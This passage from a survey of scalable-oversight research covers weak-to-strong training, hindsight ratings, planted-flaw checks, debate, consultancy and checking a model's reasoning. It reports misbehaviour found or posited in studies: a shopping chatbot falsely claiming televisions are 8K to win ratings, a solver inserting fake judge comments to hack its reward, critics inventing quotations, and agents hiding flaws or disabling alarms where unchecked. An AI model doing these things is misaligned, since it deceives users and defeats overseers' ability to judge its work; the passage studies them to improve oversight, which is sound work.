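Some of the improvement probably came from having a second try. With 16 attempts at each instruction-following task, the strong model succeeded at least once on 77.8% of tasks without critiques and on 90.8% with them. The figure was still 88.0% when the researchers deliberately reused a critique that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, whenever they could find one.

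The training results were positive but less certain:

| Task | Before training | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (14-billion-parameter student) | 61.6% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| Science questions (4-billion-parameter student) | 38.2% | 42.7% | 39.3% |

The science test had only 121 questions, and the researchers used those same questions to pick the best checkpoint. Most of the gain had disappeared by the end of training. The researchers also didn't train a comparison model with a generic instruction, such as "check your work", in place of the critique, so the results don't show how much the critic's specific comments contributed.

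The method also depends on knowing which answers are correct. Jin and colleagues keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. A supervisor who can't judge the revised answer couldn't apply this filter. If she used her own verdict instead, her mistakes would affect the training again.

### Did the student already know the answers?

Burns and colleagues accept that their results could be too optimistic, because the strong model had learned from text written by people who could do the tasks. It may have seen similar science questions, with answers, during pretraining, in which case the weak labels only had to show it which task to perform. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to draw out.

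The image experiment with a PGR of 41.5% was partly a reply to this objection. The student had learned from unlabelled images, so it had never seen an example of the classification task. A smaller student trained the same way had a PGR of 57.8%. These results show that a model can outperform its supervisor without having seen labelled answers beforehand. But people can easily recognize the objects in the images, so the experiment doesn't test knowledge beyond human ability.

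Another objection is that human mistakes may be easier for a strong model to imitate than a small model's. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, including its errors, but little in their training teaches them the errors of a particular small model. Burns and colleagues raise this problem, and their experiment that put the weak supervisor's verdict in the prompt shows how serious it could be. They suggest checking the results by having young schoolchildren supervise the strongest models.

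### When is disagreement a mistake?

A student that departs from a wrong label in a chess puzzle is clearly doing better, but this is less clear when the labels express values. Suppose a supervisor marks down flattering replies, while the pretrained model has learned that most people like them. The confidence loss could push the student towards the majority's taste, because it treats an unusual preference the same way as an error.

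Burns and colleagues reply that the student should learn what the supervisor intends without copying the supervisor's mistakes. They plan to draw out narrower concepts, such as whether a statement is true or whether code is safe to run, and use them to align an AI that can do alignment research. They assume that this doesn't require settling hard philosophical questions about human values first, but say the assumption still needs testing. The AI might have to answer such questions later in its research, and it is hard to see how a weaker supervisor would check the answers.

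In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) try to separate what the supervisor is teaching from its mistakes. In their example, a weak model demonstrates how to talk like a pirate but gets facts wrong, such as naming John Wayne as the star of a Paul Newman film. After ordinary fine-tuning on such answers, GPT-3.5 talked like a pirate but failed at a simple request for rhymes that it had handled well before.

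They instead put some of the weak answers in the strong model's prompt, have it answer the remaining questions in the same way, and fine-tune it on its answers. GPT-3.5 then kept the pirate style and named the right actor.

They are more pessimistic about ordinary fine-tuning than Burns and colleagues because, in their theoretical model, the student can represent all of the supervisor's systematic error and so filters out none of it. Their proof that the alternative works assumes that the supervisor's errors don't resemble any other concept the strong model has learned. This assumption is reasonable when the error is a wrong actor's name in a pirate's answer, but it would fail for a supervisor who means to teach helpfulness but tends to reward flattery, because the strong model has also learned how to flatter.

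## Can the supervisor be given the privileged information instead?

Developers who use weak-to-strong methods expect the supervisor to make mistakes and rely on the student not to copy all of them. They can also try to prevent the mistakes by giving the supervisor facts or explanations she would otherwise lack.

Privileged information can change the supervisor's rating if she receives it before she rates the work, whereas a privileged critic only speeds up learning and leaves any errors in the reward. How much the information helps depends on whether she understands it and can trust its source, which is often the learner itself or a similar model.

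### Waiting for the outcome

People often rate a chatbot's advice before they find out whether it was any good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in a simulated shop. The chatbot sees the price and eight features of each of three products, and the shopper has to ask about them. In one example, the shopper wants an 8K television, but none of the three is 8K. A chatbot trained on ratings from the end of the conversation claimed that two of them were. This is deceptive inflation, because the false claim raises the rating by making the shopper overestimate what she will get.

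Their remedy is to delay the rating:

1. The chatbot answers the shopper's questions.
2. A simulated shopper decides which product to buy, if any.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" simulates what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
4. The simulated shopper compares this experience with another one and picks the better.

Let $z$ be the shopper's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the facts about the products, and $U(s, z)$ how well her purchase can be expected to turn out. The two kinds of rating then estimate different things:

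$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s, z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\big[U(s, z)\big].$$

The foresight value uses facts from the shopper's own belief $b$, which the chatbot can influence. The hindsight value uses facts from the world model's estimate $P_W$, which doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can raise this value only by getting her to choose better.

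Liang and colleagues scored each purchase at −1 if the product lacked what the shopper needed. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on its price, and buying nothing scored 0. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchases scored −0.71. Training on delayed ratings instead gave an average satisfaction of 0.41 and a purchase score of 0.18.

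They then tested an 8-billion-parameter model with 200 people, who rated the chatbot after deciding and again after the outcome. Buyers learned whether the product met their requirement and could return it.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after outcome | Purchase score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

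People could hardly tell the chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. The delay therefore corrected the reward with information that any shopper can understand.

The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, purchases still scored 0.12. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model do little harm because the chatbot can't influence them. But the chatbot might still predict them. For example, if the world model always treated refurbished laptops as reliable, training would favour recommending them.

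Waiting longer also helps only if the consequences eventually become visible. Suppose that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and that a reward $k$ steps in the future counts for $\gamma^k$ times as much as an immediate one. After $N$ steps, the rewards the evaluator hasn't seen can change a comparison by at most $\gamma^{N+1}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that is about 1.1 points out of a possible 10 after 20 steps, and 0.05 after 50. This assumes that she sees each consequence as it happens. An agent assigned to protect a computer system could disable its alarms and look just as good a year later, unless someone noticed the damage.

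### Tasks with known answers

Developers can also supervise the learner on tasks whose answers they already have. They can run hidden tests on a program, compare a proof with a reference solution, or plant a flaw in a document and see whether the learner reports it. The reward on these tasks is correct even if no person could have judged the work unaided.

A small share of such tasks can be enough to discourage cheating. Suppose that an agent gains $g$ by hiding a flaw and loses $c$ if the developer catches it. If the developer knows the answer for a share $p$ of the tasks, and the agent can't tell which, then hiding flaws doesn't pay as long as

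$$p\,c > (1-p)\,g.$$

If the supervisor knows the answers to 5% of tasks, the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain to deter the agent from hiding flaws. But if the agent can recognize those tasks, it can do honest work on them and hide flaws in the rest.

Planted flaws also help separate a learner that reports the truth from one that copies its supervisor. In the example with 1,000 pieces of work, both learners matched every label once the supervisor set aside the 150 flawed pieces that looked fine to her. Adding a few correctly labelled pieces with flaws of that kind would distinguish them. But someone has to think of a flaw before planting it, so a learner could catch every planted flaw and still miss flaws that nobody thought of.

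For everything else, developers rely on generalization. The shop experiment provides some evidence about this, since the researchers had the true features of every product and trained the chatbot only on shopping. They then gave it standard tests of other behaviour:

| Test | Original model | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding or recognizing false statements (TrustLLM, average) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
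| Spotting made-up answers (HaluEval) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Spotting errors in summaries (HaluEval) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Refusing to reveal private email addresses (TrustLLM) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Both honesty and dishonesty about televisions transferred slightly to other topics. On the HaluEval tests, the two trained models differ mostly because training on immediate ratings made one of them worse. People know the answers to all of these tests, as they must for any test that can be scored, so the tests can't show what happens on tasks the supervisor can't understand.

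Correct rewards don't guarantee that a model learns something general either. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarding it according to either the reference answers or a weaker model's verdicts. Training with the reference answers gave the best accuracy on new problems, but also a much larger gap between the reward on training problems and on new ones. The researchers can't yet explain this gap.

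### Debate and consultancy

When nobody has the answer, another model may be able to point out what the supervisor is missing. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks one. Its proponents hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In most of these experiments, they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

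In the early successes, the judge couldn't see the evidence. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researchers who introduced the consultancy comparison hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories hidden from the judges, and judges did significantly better with debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with language models as debaters. The models could read a science-fiction story and quote from it, and software marked each quotation that matched the text.

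| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. But the judges saw passages from the story as well as arguments about them, and the software made the quotations trustworthy. Debate loses this advantage when the judge can already read everything. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate beat randomly assigned consultancy on every task tested. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had information the judge lacked, and results were mixed elsewhere.

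Consultancy is also easy to beat. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out that a judge will naturally do better hearing both sides than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They also argue that a judge's accuracy is the wrong measure for training. If a judge believes whatever a model says and the model is honest, her accuracy is high, but the model would get the same reward by lying.

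They instead measure how much more a model earns by arguing for the truth:

$$\text{score difference} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}},$$

where $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge gives to the model's answer when it argues for the right one, and $p_{\text{false}}$ the probability when it argues for the wrong one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, it is 0. In a small test with 100 arithmetic problems, debate gave the largest difference, and consultancy did worse than rewarding the model for agreeing with the judge's initial opinion.

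### When the judge can already see the evidence

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programs and logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. One copy of a strong model proposes an answer and defends it. Another copy, the critic, tells the judge whether it agrees and why. (This kind of critic doesn't estimate future reward.) In their version of consultancy, the model defends its own answer without a critic.

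They scored the judges with a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate (points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
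| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized the critic's opinion. Each pair met both conditions or neither, so these five pairs can't show whether either condition would be enough alone. In every pair, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that ability alone doesn't predict whether debate will help.

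Where debate helped, it reduced the judge's approval rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In training, approving wrong answers would reward flawed work. The judge already had all the facts, so the critic helped by drawing attention to what they meant, much as a pathologist's report does for a biopsy image. A single critique gave the whole benefit, and further rounds of argument changed almost nothing. Using a second consultant instead of a critic, which the researchers tried only on the programs, didn't help as much.

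### People and weaker models as judges

People may be better than weak models at using a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic.

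| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% (could be chance) |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 72.3% | 47.5% |

With consultancy, people's accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance. So debate corrected some false beliefs, though people were still wrong in more than 40% of cases.

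The paper's title slightly overstates its results for models. GPT-5.2 improved, and so did GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro when their prompts gave them a belief about the topic. The larger models were also right about 85% of the time or more before any debate, so they had less room to improve than people did. The results for Gemma are more worrying, because its accuracy fell to about chance after it read the arguments.

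Combining people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting them discuss the debate before voting added nothing. Panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 didn't gain significantly from voting, probably because they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Settling the disagreement first

A weak judge might do better if the stronger models settled their disagreement before she decided. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models start with different answers to an expert-level question. In each round, they look for the point on which their disagreement depends, and either can adopt the other's answer. They stop when they agree or after five rounds. The judge then reads the discussion and answers the question.

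The researchers used only questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. Averaged over three sets of questions, two pairs of models and two weak judges, the results were:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who don't see each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| Joint resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant's first answer | 64.6% |

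Joint resolution helped the weakest judges most. With one pair of models, it beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judge, but did about 3 points worse for two stronger judges.

The judges gained by deferring to the models, though, and probably not by understanding more. When the two models agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. On average, a judge who knew which model was stronger would have done slightly better by accepting that model's first answer. Jiang and colleagues assume the models are honestly looking for the truth, and they didn't use the method for training. If the judge's approval became the reward, two models could get it by agreeing on anything, and the judge would be much like the one who believes whatever she is told.

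### Training with debate

Better verdicts on fixed answers don't guarantee better training, because the learner adapts to the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this by training one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share $r$ of the judge's eight verdicts that favoured the solution, and the critic's reward was $1-r$. The researchers used the reference answers only to measure the results.

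Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments written to look as if they came from the judge or a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, these comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions, and later in nearly all of them. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

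The best accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with the reference answers as the reward. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training on the judge's own reward and training on a correct one. It raised peak accuracy by only two percentage points, but it also avoided the later decline, which matters more because developers without reference answers can't tell when to stop training. Debate also slowed training, partly because half of each batch went to the critic.

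The critic could also mislead the judge. With no limit on the length of its critiques, it won almost every time by writing more. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less space to explain a subtle error. Even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, the critic learned to object to nearly everything, because it got no reward for agreeing.

When the judge couldn't reason before answering, the critic invented quotations and mistakes. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy nearly to the level reached with the stronger judge. This differs from the finding that further rounds of argument add nothing, but that finding came from models that hadn't been trained to win.

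In a separate experiment, the researchers used the reference answers to train critics, which still had to persuade the judge. The critics learned to recognize which solutions were right but improved only slowly at convincing the judge, perhaps because it resisted changing its verdicts or was inconsistent.

These experiments used a judge not far below the solver in ability, and oversight may get harder as the difference grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) fitted trends to contests between weaker and stronger models. They measured ability with Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means winning about 10 games out of 11. If the strongest system is 400 points above the first overseer, they estimate that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, even with the best number of intermediate models, each overseeing the next. Their estimates for the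 three other oversight games they studied were 9% to 14%. The debate estimate falls for stronger systems.

### Reading the learner's reasoning

The learner may be the best source of information about its work. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, it sometimes revealed this by mentioning the instruction. A learner's internal activity can also be informative, as MechELK showed by finding correct knowledge behind wrong or evasive answers. But the learner's reasoning and internal activity can become less informative if developers train it to avoid whatever a supervisor objects to in them, because this training rewards hiding a bad plan as much as abandoning it.

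Written reasoning can mislead even without such training. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites evidence that models' reasoning can omit factors that biased the answer, and that an explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its conclusion. The paper therefore examines what a person can establish by checking parts of a model's claim, without access to its internals.

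In one of their examples, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer picks one of its $J$ requirements at random, such as a speaker's available hours, and checks it against fixed records. If there is a conflict, she has at least a $1/J$ chance of finding it, whatever the model writes. If she always skipped the same requirements, a model that knew which ones could put the conflicts there. Choosing at random makes her oversights unpredictable, so they are no longer systematic errors. If the check's result sets the reward, the condition for known answers also applies, with $p$ as the chance of catching a flaw.

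Her mistakes limit how much she can check. Suppose a schedule conflicts with only one of 50 requirements. To have a 95% chance of checking that one, she has to check 48 of them. If she makes a mistake in 2% of checks, and rejects a schedule as soon as one check fails, she will accept a schedule with no conflicts only 38% of the time ($0.98^{48} \approx 0.38$).

Some claims can be checked much more efficiently. To test whether $AB = C$ for three large matrices, a person can pick a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. If the claim is false, each test detects the error at least half the time, so the claim passes five tests with probability at most 1/32. With the same 2% rate of mistakes, the person would accept a true claim about 90% of the time.

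Most of what an agent does has no such test. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also ran simulations on difficult science and general-knowledge questions, using a language model as the verifier instead of a person, with no guarantee that a false answer would fail a check. Answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.
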